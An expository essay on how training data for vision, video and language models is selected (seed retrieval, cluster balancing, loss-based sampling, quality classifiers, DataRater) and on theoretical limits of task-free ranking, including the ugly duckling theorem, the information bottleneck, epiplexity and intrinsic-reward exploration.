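Critics object that such tests favour data selected to resemble them. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* notes that the sources of LVD-142M closely match the tasks used to evaluate DINOv2. Yang and colleagues warn that a model built this way may do badly on future data with a different distribution. The DINOv2 team removed near-copies of test images, so the scores do not come from memorising answers. The criticism is that the seeds determine in advance which kinds of picture the network learns well.

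### V-JEPA 2 and uncurated video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) adapted seed retrieval to about 1.4 million hours of YouTube video. They cut the videos into scenes, kept the 316 million that lasted at least four seconds, and used DINOv2 to embed the middle frame of each. They grouped these embeddings into 1.5 million clusters. They kept a cluster only if at least one video from four target datasets fell into it: Kinetics (human actions), Something-Something (people handling objects), COIN (instructional videos) and EpicKitchen (videos filmed in kitchens). This left about 210,000 clusters, containing 115 million scenes.

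The team also controlled how often training drew from each cluster. The weight of cluster *c* was

*w*_c = Σ_d *w*_d × *N*_dc / *N*_d

where *w*_d is the weight of target dataset *d*, *N*_d is its number of videos and *N*_dc is how many of them fell into the cluster. Kinetics had a weight of 0.7 and Something-Something 0.125. A cluster with 1% of the Kinetics videos and 2% of the Something-Something videos, and none from the other two, would get 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.0095. People set these weights, partly according to how many scenes each target had retrieved.

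Assran and colleagues trained two sizes of network on the YouTube video with and without this selection. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Retrieval target? | 300M weights, uncurated | 300M weights, curated | 1B weights, uncurated | 1B weights, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| COIN | Yes | 83.2 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Something-Something | Yes | 70.9 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
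| Kinetics | Yes | 82.9 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 86.5 |

Selection improved results on all three tests whose training videos had been used as targets, but made almost no difference on ImageNet. This is the pattern to expect if the method mainly makes the training data more like the targets. The evidence is weak, though, because ImageNet was the only unrelated test and it consists of still pictures.

A longer experiment suggests that uncurated video can also limit how much a network gains from further training. Assran and colleagues trained the larger network on two mixtures, both of which included Kinetics, Something-Something, ImageNet and a set of tutorial videos. The mixtures differed only in their YouTube video, which was selected in one and uncurated in the other. YouTube video makes up about 19% of the samples in the standard mixture. The average score on the four tests in the table rose at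 about the same rate for both mixtures until epoch 600 (an epoch is 300 training steps). After that, the network trained on selected video kept improving, while the network trained on uncurated video did not.

A comparison that stopped at epoch 500 would have found little benefit from curation. Both mixtures contained datasets that people had assembled by hand, so the experiment does not compare human selection with no selection. Three of the four scores again came from retrieval targets. Assran and colleagues do not establish why the curves separated. The uncurated mixture may have run out of material useful for these tests while still containing plenty that was useful for others.

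### Balancing clusters

Clustering can also select data without seeds. Ordinary *k*-means places *k* centres among the embeddings and assigns every image to its nearest centre. Taking the same number of images from each cluster reduces the dominance of common images, but not enough, because *k*-means places many centres in dense regions. If product photographs occupy 900 of 1,000 clusters, 90% of the sample will still be product photographs.

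Vo and colleagues (2024) addressed this by clustering the centres, then clustering the new centres, and so on. The 900 product clusters might merge into a handful of larger groups, and dividing the sample evenly from the top level down gives rarer subjects a bigger share. *DINOv3* used five levels, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top. *SigLino* (2025) used four levels to reduce 2.3 billion images from two public collections to 200 million.

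This rule assumes that every cluster matters about equally, instead of assuming that frequent things matter more, but neither assumption comes from the data. The embedding also determines what counts as one kind of thing. If it ignores colour, ripe and unripe tomatoes fall into one cluster and share its places in the training set.

These embeddings trace back to ImageNet-22k. The images for DINOv2 were selected using an encoder trained on that dataset. DINOv2 then supplied the embeddings for DINOv3's clusters and V-JEPA 2's video scenes, and a version of DINOv3 supplied those for *SigLino*. The choices of ImageNet's creators can therefore influence a dataset several steps later, even if its designers use no labels or seeds. None of these papers repeats the selection with an unrelated encoder, so the size of this influence is unknown.

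Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning in Underwater Acoustic Analysis*, applied cluster balancing to more than eight years of recordings from 11 underwater microphones. Their method, which they call fully automated, also uses the signals that ships broadcast about their identity and position, because ship noise barely stands out from the background and is hard to find in so much sound. They kept all recordings of ships that appeared in fewer than about 250 ten-second windows and sampled the more common ships less often. They then added these 25,021 windows to 323,532 chosen by clustering.

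Hummel and colleagues trained a network on recordings selected by clustering, with ship recordings deliberately added. It identified ship types with 56.7% accuracy on one test, compared with 49.2% for a network trained on a random sample of the same size. On a second test, from a rather different sea environment, the scores were 53.1% and 52.0%. They did not test the clustering alone, so the improvement may come partly from the added ships. Whether to add ships also depends on the purpose of the network, since a biologist listening for whales might want them removed.

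### Pixio's sampling rule

Pixio's designers let the training loss do most of the selecting. They first trained a version of Pixio on the raw collection and recorded how badly it reconstructed each image. They then accepted image *i* if

*l*ᵢ ≥ *u*, with *u* drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

where *l*ᵢ is the image's reconstruction loss. An image with a loss of 0.2 therefore has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a loss of 0.8 has an 80% chance. A shoe on a white background is easy to reconstruct and usually drops out, while a crowded market tends to stay.

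Pages of text caused a problem. A network that sees only part of a document can rarely infer the exact shapes of the hidden letters, so documents can have a high loss. The rule would then favour them, although Yang and colleagues wanted fewer. They therefore also removed images whose colours have low entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of pixels in colour range *k*. A page that is 95% white and 5% black has an entropy of about 0.2, while a picture spread evenly over 16 colour ranges has ln 16, or about 2.8. The filter could also catch a snowfield or an X-ray, since it measures colour and not text.

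The loss alone could not show whether a picture was hard because it was rich or because its details were arbitrary. People made that distinction when they decided that documents had too little variety of scene to justify their share of the training data. Two other automatic rules failed in similar ways. Choosing the hardest images during training gave unreliable results early on, when the network had not yet learned which images were hard. Choosing images with many edges favoured grass, fabric and brick walls.

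With both filters, the error in estimating indoor depth fell from 0.351 to 0.321, and the ADE20K segmentation score rose from 44.7 to 46.8. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.2% to 59.5%, still far below the 75.2% from training on ImageNet-21k, whose pictures are similar to those in the test. This modest filtering improved all the reported scores without using any benchmark's pictures as seeds.

Driving scenes show the same trade-off less clearly. Yang and colleagues trained depth estimators on five computer-generated datasets and then tested them on real pictures, including KITTI, a set of road scenes photographed from a car. On KITTI, Pixio's relative error was 0.083, compared with 0.081 for DINOv3 and 0.074 for the larger DINOv2. The researchers attribute DINOv2's lower error to its training data, which included over a million street-level images from a collection called Mapillary. DINOv2's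 data also included a million web images retrieved using KITTI's own training pictures as seeds.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Yang and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only the depth estimator on KITTI, Pixio had an error of 2.210, lower than DINOv2's 2.424. DINOv2 had also used NYUv2, the indoor depth dataset, as a seed, yet Pixio had the lower error on NYUv2 in both tests. Training an encoder on similar pictures seems to help most when the depth estimator has to work on a kind of scene it was not trained on, and even then the training method can matter more.

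### What "quality" means in text filters

Developers of language models choose which web pages to train on. In an early method, Wenzek and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on Wikipedia and used it to score other text. They treated pages that the model predicted well as higher quality, which favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia.

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a large collaborative project from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with a different reference. Its classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from a mix of instructions with answers, mostly written by AI models, and popular explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for things to be explained simply. The project kept the 10% of pages that scored as most similar to this mix, so quality here meant resemblance to a helpful answer. The team chose this reference because models trained on the resulting pages scored better on a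 set of benchmarks than models trained on pages chosen with more traditional references. When the team asked people to rate pages directly, filters that agreed more with those ratings did not reliably produce better models.

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset, by selecting web pages according to a written definition of educational value. The company used the language model Llama 3 70B to score about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching at school level, then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens out of about 15 trillion. Models trained on the filtered data scored about 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, up from about 33% without the filter. A stricter threshold improved results further on tests of knowledge but worsened them on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps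 because pages about practical tasks, such as getting a sofa through a door, have little value in a classroom.

In both projects, a model scored billions of pages without anyone checking each score. People on each project had already decided what a high score meant, by choosing examples in one and writing a prompt in the other.

### Learning the value of data

*DataRater*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, trains a rating network without examples of quality or a written definition of it. The network gives each document a weight, and training adjusts these weights according to how they affect another model's learning.

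A single training step shows the principle. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss on document *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. The language model's weights *θ* change to

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η* Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

Now measure the new model's loss on separate, held-out text, *L*_out, and call its gradient *g*_out. The effect of a document's weight on this loss is

slope for *w*ᵢ = −*η* *g*_out·*g*ᵢ

This slope is called a meta-gradient because computing it requires differentiating through a training step. Suppose the model has two parameters, *η* is 0.01 and *g*_out is (1, 0). A document with gradient (2, 1) has a slope of −0.02, so raising its weight lowers the held-out loss. A document with gradient (−1, 3) has a slope of 0.01, so its weight should fall. The rating network learns from these slopes over many steps and documents, and can then score text it has not seen.

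*DataRater*'s outer objective is the error in predicting the next token of held-out text. In its experiments, the held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, so nobody had to pick a higher-quality sample. On one collection, discarding low-rated text cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by nearly half. The method can learn to give low ratings to garbled text or misread scans without anyone describing them.

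The ratings still depend on what the held-out text contains. If it is all computer code, the gradient of a poem is less likely to align with *g*_out, and the poem's rating will tend to fall. If the held-out text comes from the same collection, the standard is that collection's mixture, including whatever its compilers put in. The outer objective is also an average over tokens, so rare facts get as little weight as they do in the ordinary loss.

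Some proposals from 2026 use no reference set. One is to select data by epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from it.

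## What can be ranked from data without a task

Long before anyone proposed epiplexity, researchers asked whether data alone could determine a ranking. Several of their results imply that it cannot unless the learner already has some preferences.

### The ugly duckling theorem

A system that could tell which things are alike could group its inputs and ignore the differences within each group. One simple measure of likeness is the number of properties two things share. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that this measure fails if every property counts equally. According to his ugly duckling theorem, a duckling then shares as many properties with a swan as two swans share with each other.

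Suppose there are two swans and a duckling. The first swan is white and stands on the left, the second is white and stands on the right, and the duckling is grey and stands on the left. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each bird, and two predicates count as one if they are true of the same birds. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | First swan | Second swan | Duckling |
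|---|---|---|---|
| White and grey | no | no | no |
| White and on the left | yes | no | no |
| On the right | no | yes | no |
| Grey | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| On the left | yes | no | yes |
| White or on the left, but not both | no | yes | yes |
| White or grey | yes | yes | yes |

The two swans share "white" and "white or grey". The first swan and the duckling share "on the left" and "white or grey". The second swan and the duckling share "white or on the left, but not both" and "white or grey". Every pair shares exactly two predicates. With *n* objects, every pair shares 2^(*n*−2), so the counts stay equal when more birds are added.

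Giving "white" more weight than predicates that seem contrived, such as "white or on the left, but not both", can make the swans the most similar pair. If "white" has a weight of 5 and every other predicate a weight of 1, the swans score 6 and the other pairs 2. But logic doesn't provide these weights or show which predicates are contrived. If we call a bird "odd" when it is white or on the left, but not both, then a bird is white exactly when it is odd or on the left, but not both. To someone who started with "odd" and "left", "white" would be the contrived predicate.

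The theorem assumes a finite number of objects, gives equal weight to every logical combination of properties, and ignores how often properties occur together. Among a million birds, white feathers may often occur with long necks, and a learner could use such regularities to form groups. The learner would still need measurements to find them in, and in a neural network these depend on the encoding and the architecture. The weights given to properties need not come from a person's goals, but a count of shared properties cannot supply them.

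### Separating the factors behind the data

Even unlimited data may not show which properties are basic. Some researchers hoped that unsupervised learning could find a "disentangled" representation of a set of images, in which each underlying factor, such as shape or colour, is stored in its own number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that unsupervised learning cannot do this without assumptions about both the model and the data.

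Two factors are enough to show why. Let shape *s* and colour *c* be independent, each following a Gaussian bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Define two new factors:

*u* = (*s* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *c*)/√2

These are also independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, because the cloud of possible (*s*, *c*) pairs is perfectly round and the formulas only turn and flip it. Any process that makes images from *s* and *c* can be rewritten to make the same images, with the same frequencies, from *u* and *v*, so no number of images can show which pair is the real one. But an encoder that separates *s* from *c* mixes up *u* and *v*. For example, changing only the colour of an image, from *s* = 1, *c* = 0 to *s* = 1, *c* = 1, moves *u* from 0.71 to 1.41 and *v* from 0.71 to 0.

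*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) states the theorem for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. If the factors aren't Gaussian, one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate them all, and then undo the stretching. This gives another set of factors that fits the data equally well, but changing one original factor changes every new one.

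Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods, which produced the statistical properties their losses encouraged. However, identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require supervision. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

The theorem does not rule out learning something useful from images alone. The numbers *u* and *v* contain all the information in *s* and *c*, and a linear probe can recover shape by adding them. Consistent with this, Locatello and colleagues found no clear sign that disentangled representations let a system learn later tasks from fewer examples. But a system cannot identify shape as a separate factor from the images alone, which it would need to do to rank shape above colour.

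Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the images are known to be linear mixtures of non-Gaussian factors, rotating the factors changes their statistics, so the original factors can be found. The content–style theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues instead relies on pairs of views that differ only in style.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) approached relevance through data compression in *The information bottleneck method*. Compression that discards detail needs a measure of which losses matter. In the standard theory, engineers supply that measure as a distortion function, such as squared pixel error. Tishby and colleagues pointed out that the right function is rarely known, and that an arbitrary function leads to an arbitrary choice of which features to keep.

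They replaced the distortion function with a second variable, *Y*, and counted information in the signal *X* as relevant if it helps predict *Y*. The method looks for a compressed version *T* of the signal that minimises

*I*(*X*;*T*) − *β* *I*(*T*;*Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term is the amount of *X* that *T* keeps, and the second rewards whatever *T* reveals about *Y*. The constant *β* sets how many bits of storage one bit about *Y* is worth.

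Suppose a hospital monitor records only whether a patient's blood pressure is falling and whether the patient is moving. The two readings are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, so the record *X* contains two bits. Let *β* be 2. In one version, *Y* is whether the patient needs a drug to raise blood pressure, which depends only on the pressure reading. In the other, *Y* is whether the patient is about to leave the bed, which depends only on movement.

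| What *T* keeps | *I*(*X*;*T*) | Total if *Y* is the drug | Total if *Y* is leaving the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | 1 | **−1** | 1 |
| Movement | 1 | 1 | **−1** |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best *T* keeps pressure in the first case and movement in the second, even though the recordings are identical. The best *T* also depends on *β*. When *β* is 0.5, keeping the useful bit gives a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the total of 0 from keeping nothing.

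The method does take over part of the designer's work. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best *T* assigns an input *x* to a code *t* with probability

*p*(*t*|*x*) ∝ *p*(*t*) e^(−*β* *D*)

where *D* measures how much the predictions of *Y* from *x* differ from those from *t*. Inputs that lead to the same predictions can share a code at no cost. If *Y* is the drug, "falling and moving" and "falling and still" merge without anyone listing movement as irrelevant. Given *Y*, the measure of distortion follows from the statistics.

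But the method assumes that *Y* and its statistical relationship to *X* are given. In speech, for instance, Tishby and colleagues suggest using the transcript as *Y* to recognise words and the speaker's identity to recognise voices. A recording compressed for recognising words could lose the accent needed to recognise the voice. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, adds that *T* can never contain more information about *Y* than *X* does.

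Self-supervised learning uses another part of the data as *Y*, such as the stretches of signal hidden from CARMEN, so designers still choose *Y* when they decide what to hide.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that has no target variable *Y*. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset. It ranks whole datasets, or different arrangements of the same dataset, but not the parts of a single input.

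Older measures of information are poor guides to what is worth learning. Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the data, is highest for pure noise. So is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Another measure, sophistication, separates structure from noise but puts no limit on computation. An encrypted file may therefore count as simple because a short program could produce it, even though nobody without the key could find any pattern in it.

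Epiplexity limits the computation. Let *X* be the dataset, treated as a random draw, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and generate datasets with those probabilities, within a time limit *T*. The best program is

*P*\* = the *P* in 𝒫_T that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. If there is a tie, the shortest program wins. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

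*S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

Epiplexity is therefore the length of the best model, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable when the observer uses it. Here are some invented but plausible values for three datasets of a million bits each:

| Data | Best program | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | "Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability" | 100 | 1,000,000 |
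| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | "Alternate, starting at random" | 150 | 1 |
| Text-like data | Many rules of spelling and grammar | 50,000 | 600,000 |

In the third case, the rules take 50,000 bits to write down but save about 400,000, so the best program includes them. If another 50,000 bits of rules saved only 10,000 more, the best program would leave them out. Noise and repetition both have low epiplexity, noise because no rule helps and repetition because one short rule is enough.

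The time limit matters for pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a secret seed into a long string. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output has almost no epiplexity and nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit as datasets get larger, but the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic, much slower than their estimates for real data.

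### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate adds up how far the loss during training lies above the final loss:

*S* ≈ Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *L*_final)

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on each new piece of data before the network trains on it. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final value. Suppose a network reads six blocks of 1,000 bits from each kind of data, with these average losses per bit:

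| Data | Loss in each block | Final loss | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repetitive | 0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Structured | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.60 | 860 |

For the structured data, the gaps are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03 and 0. The estimate is their sum, 0.86, multiplied by 1,000 bits per block. It rises when the loss keeps falling, not merely when the loss is high. In the noisy-television problem, by contrast, random images keep attracting an agent that is rewarded for surprise.

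Finzi and colleagues saw all three patterns in cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where each cell changes according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The loss quickly reached its minimum under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns. It did not fall under rule 30, and it kept falling slowly under rule 54, which gave high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the rule does not determine how much a limited learner can extract from the data.

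The area under the curve is only a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, which *Requential Coding* (2026) describes in detail. A student network generates possible training examples, and a stronger teacher network determines which to accept. A short message records each choice. Anyone with all the messages can rebuild the student exactly, so the messages' total length measures the information in the student. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the heuristic. The heuristic's estimate tends to be several times higher, but the two methods ranked the data similarly in the four groups of datasets that Finzi and colleagues compared.

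### Ordering, text and images

Rearranging a dataset can change its epiplexity even though its Shannon entropy stays the same. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks with 1 million to 160 million weights on records of chess games in two formats, using 5 billion tokens in each. One format listed the moves and then the final position, which is simple to calculate from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game could have reached it.

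Position-first records were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small computing budgets. The team then took a network of 10 million weights trained on each format and fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks were about equally good at solving hard chess puzzles, but the one trained on position-first records was much better at judging, on a nine-point scale, which side was ahead.

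This result fits the idea that higher epiplexity gives a network more to reuse, but the format of the training records could also explain it. In the judging task, the input was a position followed by an answer. The network trained on position-first records had already been trained to predict from a position, while the other network's records had positions only at the end. The similar format could have helped even if both networks had learned the same amount of structure.

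Hiding information can also raise epiplexity. In another experiment, the data were sequences of eight symbols, each preceded by a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The network only had to read the table when all of it was visible, but had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence when all of it was hidden. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was hidden, because the network had to learn to do both. The amount of structure thus depended on a choice about how to mask the data, as did the usefulness of Pixio's representations.

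Text and images differed more. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small computer-generated images, converted to grey and fed to the network one pixel at a time. With a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

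For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data. With no limit on computation, their estimate becomes

*S* = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × *D*₀^*b* × *D*^(1−*b*)

where *D* is the number of tokens and *b* and *D*₀ are constants that describe how the loss falls as training data increase. For a trillion tokens, their constants give these values:

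| Data | Epiplexity (billion nats) |
|---|---|
| Text | 62 |
| Pictures as 32×32 learned codes | 9.6 |
| Video as learned codes | 5.2 |
| Pictures as 32×32 pixels | 3.5 |

Only about 3% of the total information in text is epiplexity, but text still has about 18 times the epiplexity of pictures represented as pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks, including controlling robots and forecasting.

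The gap between text and pictures also depends on how people encode the pictures. Learned codes, which each stand for a patch of pixels, nearly triple the value per token, perhaps partly because a code covers much more of a picture than a pixel does. The constants for text come from a different study than those for pictures and video, and comparing them required adjustments. The comparison is good evidence that these networks learn more per token from text, but it does not show that images contain less structure for every possible learner.

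### Choosing training data by epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues tested the link to data selection using Adaptive Data Optimization, a method Jiang and colleagues published in 2025. While a model trains, this method draws more text from sources whose loss is falling quickly. Jiang and colleagues had used it to train models with 1.3 billion weights on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. These models did better on a set of seven tasks, and at predicting two other text collections, than models trained with ordinary sampling.

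Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity from the training curves and found that it was higher for the adaptive method. The result is encouraging because neither the seven tasks nor the other collections had guided the selection. But it comes from comparing only two ways of sampling one collection, and a method that seeks out falling losses would be expected to increase the area under the loss curve.

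A follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), uses epiplexity directly. It fits a scaling law to the loss on each source of data, predicts the epiplexity that more text from that source would add, and chooses each batch to maximise the gain. To guide data generation, it measures how much the learner's loss falls on a stored sample of past training data.

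*PRECOCIAL* (October 2026) offers a broader test. It measured the epiplexity of artificial data from 26 programs, using a very small network given 40,000 sequences from each. It also trained other networks, first on these data and then briefly on ordinary text. Networks trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia articles better (the rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity was −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data, which estimates its randomness, was almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.08).

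Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. *PRECOCIAL* ran three automated searches for programs that would improve the prediction of Wikipedia text. In two of them, the program kept after the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the final program, which led to better predictions.

### Dependence on the observer

A dataset's epiplexity depends on how much computation the observer can use. In practice, the observer is a particular kind of network trained by a particular method, so the choice of architecture also affects the estimate. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be too small to reverse large differences between datasets.

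More computation can even reduce the amount of structure measured. In another experiment with rule 54, networks had to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead. Those that predicted the final row directly had to learn shortcuts, such as how patterns move and collide, and their epiplexity at first rose with computation. Another version wrote out the row after every four steps. Above a certain computing budget, this version became the better model and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues think such drops are uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets.

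Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises and notes that epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Data that offers one learner a lot of structure to learn may therefore offer another almost none.

Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data regardless of content, so it cannot show whether that structure will help with a particular task. A hospital that chose its training data by epiplexity alone might favor a large collection of chess games over a record of a patient's penicillin allergy, because the games can support an intricate model while the allergy takes only a few bits to record.

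## Agents that explore without an external reward

An agent that acts can choose what it sees next, unlike a network that learns from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, people usually guide those choices with an external score, such as the points in a video game. An intrinsic reward is instead a number that the agent computes from its own predictions or learning. People still write the formula, but they don't list the places or events worth exploring. Which ones earn a reward depends on what the agent has already experienced.

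### Four intrinsic rewards

**Prediction error** rewards an agent for events that it failed to predict. The agent observes *x*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and predicts the next observation. Its reward is

*r* = −log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *p* is the probability that its model gave to what actually happened. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits, and a certain one earns nothing. Apart from the unit, this is the loss that language models minimise. Here, training the model lowers the error while the agent looks for situations that raise it.

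**Random network distillation** replaces the agent's real prediction problem with an artificial one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a target network *f* with random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network *f̂* learns to reproduce the list. The reward is the second network's error:

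*r* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The second network is trained to reproduce the target network's arbitrary outputs. It does this best for observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

**Learning progress** rewards a fall in error:

*r* = *L*_before − *L*_after

The two terms are the model's errors on an observation before and after learning from it. Like epiplexity, this reward is high only when the model's predictions improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, along with an early form of the prediction-error reward.

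**Empowerment** measures how much an agent's actions influence its later states. For a state *s*, it is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is the later state, *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this information into two parts:

*I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

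The first term measures the variety of later states, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once the action is known. An agent in the middle of a room that can step in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps hit a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of about 1.6 bits. If every step takes it somewhere random, the two terms cancel and its empowerment is zero.

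Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes it as an attempt to unify drives as different as gaining money, status and health. Designers choose how many consecutive actions to include when measuring their effects. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that calculating the exact value takes a great deal of computation, so most systems approximate it.

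### Why prediction error stays with the coin

Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each of which shows a 0 or a 1 every second. The first always shows 0, the second shows fair coin flips, and the third repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. An untrained model gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, so its error is 1 bit on every screen. Suppose it learns to predict the first screen within 100 symbols and the third within 200. The table scales the random network distillation reward so that an unfamiliar picture earns 1.

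| Reward | When | Constant | Coin | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction error | After 100 symbols | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error | After 200 symbols | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random network distillation | After 100 symbols | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | Over the first 100 symbols | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
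| Learning progress | Over the next 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learning progress | After that | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction error has no favourite at the start, but after learning it favours only the coin. Practice doesn't help, because even a perfect model gives each side a probability of 1/2 and has an error of 1 bit on every toss. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general relationship for an ideal learner:

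expected prediction error = information gain + noise entropy

Information gain is how much an observation reveals about the way the environment works. Noise entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for an observer who already knew how it works. An agent's error in predicting a learnable pattern is all information gain and disappears as the agent learns, but its error in predicting a coin toss is all noise and persists. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore spend its time in front of a screen of static, which is known as the noisy-television problem.

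Learning progress first favours the constant signal, which is easiest to learn, then the pattern, and finally nothing. It never favours the coin.

Random network distillation stops rewarding the agent for watching the coin because the prediction target depends only on the current picture, and the coin has only two pictures. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the coin from the pattern and gives no reward for working out the pattern's order. Real static is harder to learn than the coin because the picture is slightly different every time.

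### Curiosity without game scores

Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, a four-legged robot, two-player Pong and two mazes. The researchers used game scores only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns one point for every moment it stays alive plays well.

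Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. The team therefore had the agents predict an encoder's representation of the next frame. Some agents used an encoder with fixed random weights. Others used one that learned, as StarWM does, to infer the agent's action from what changed on the screen. Agents with the learned encoder outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with the random encoder in 70%.

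Some agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score, which is a harder test than beating random play. In a larger training run, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

Breakout shows why curiosity can also produce a good score. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks for points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. Staying alive and hitting bricks therefore increase both the prediction error and the score.

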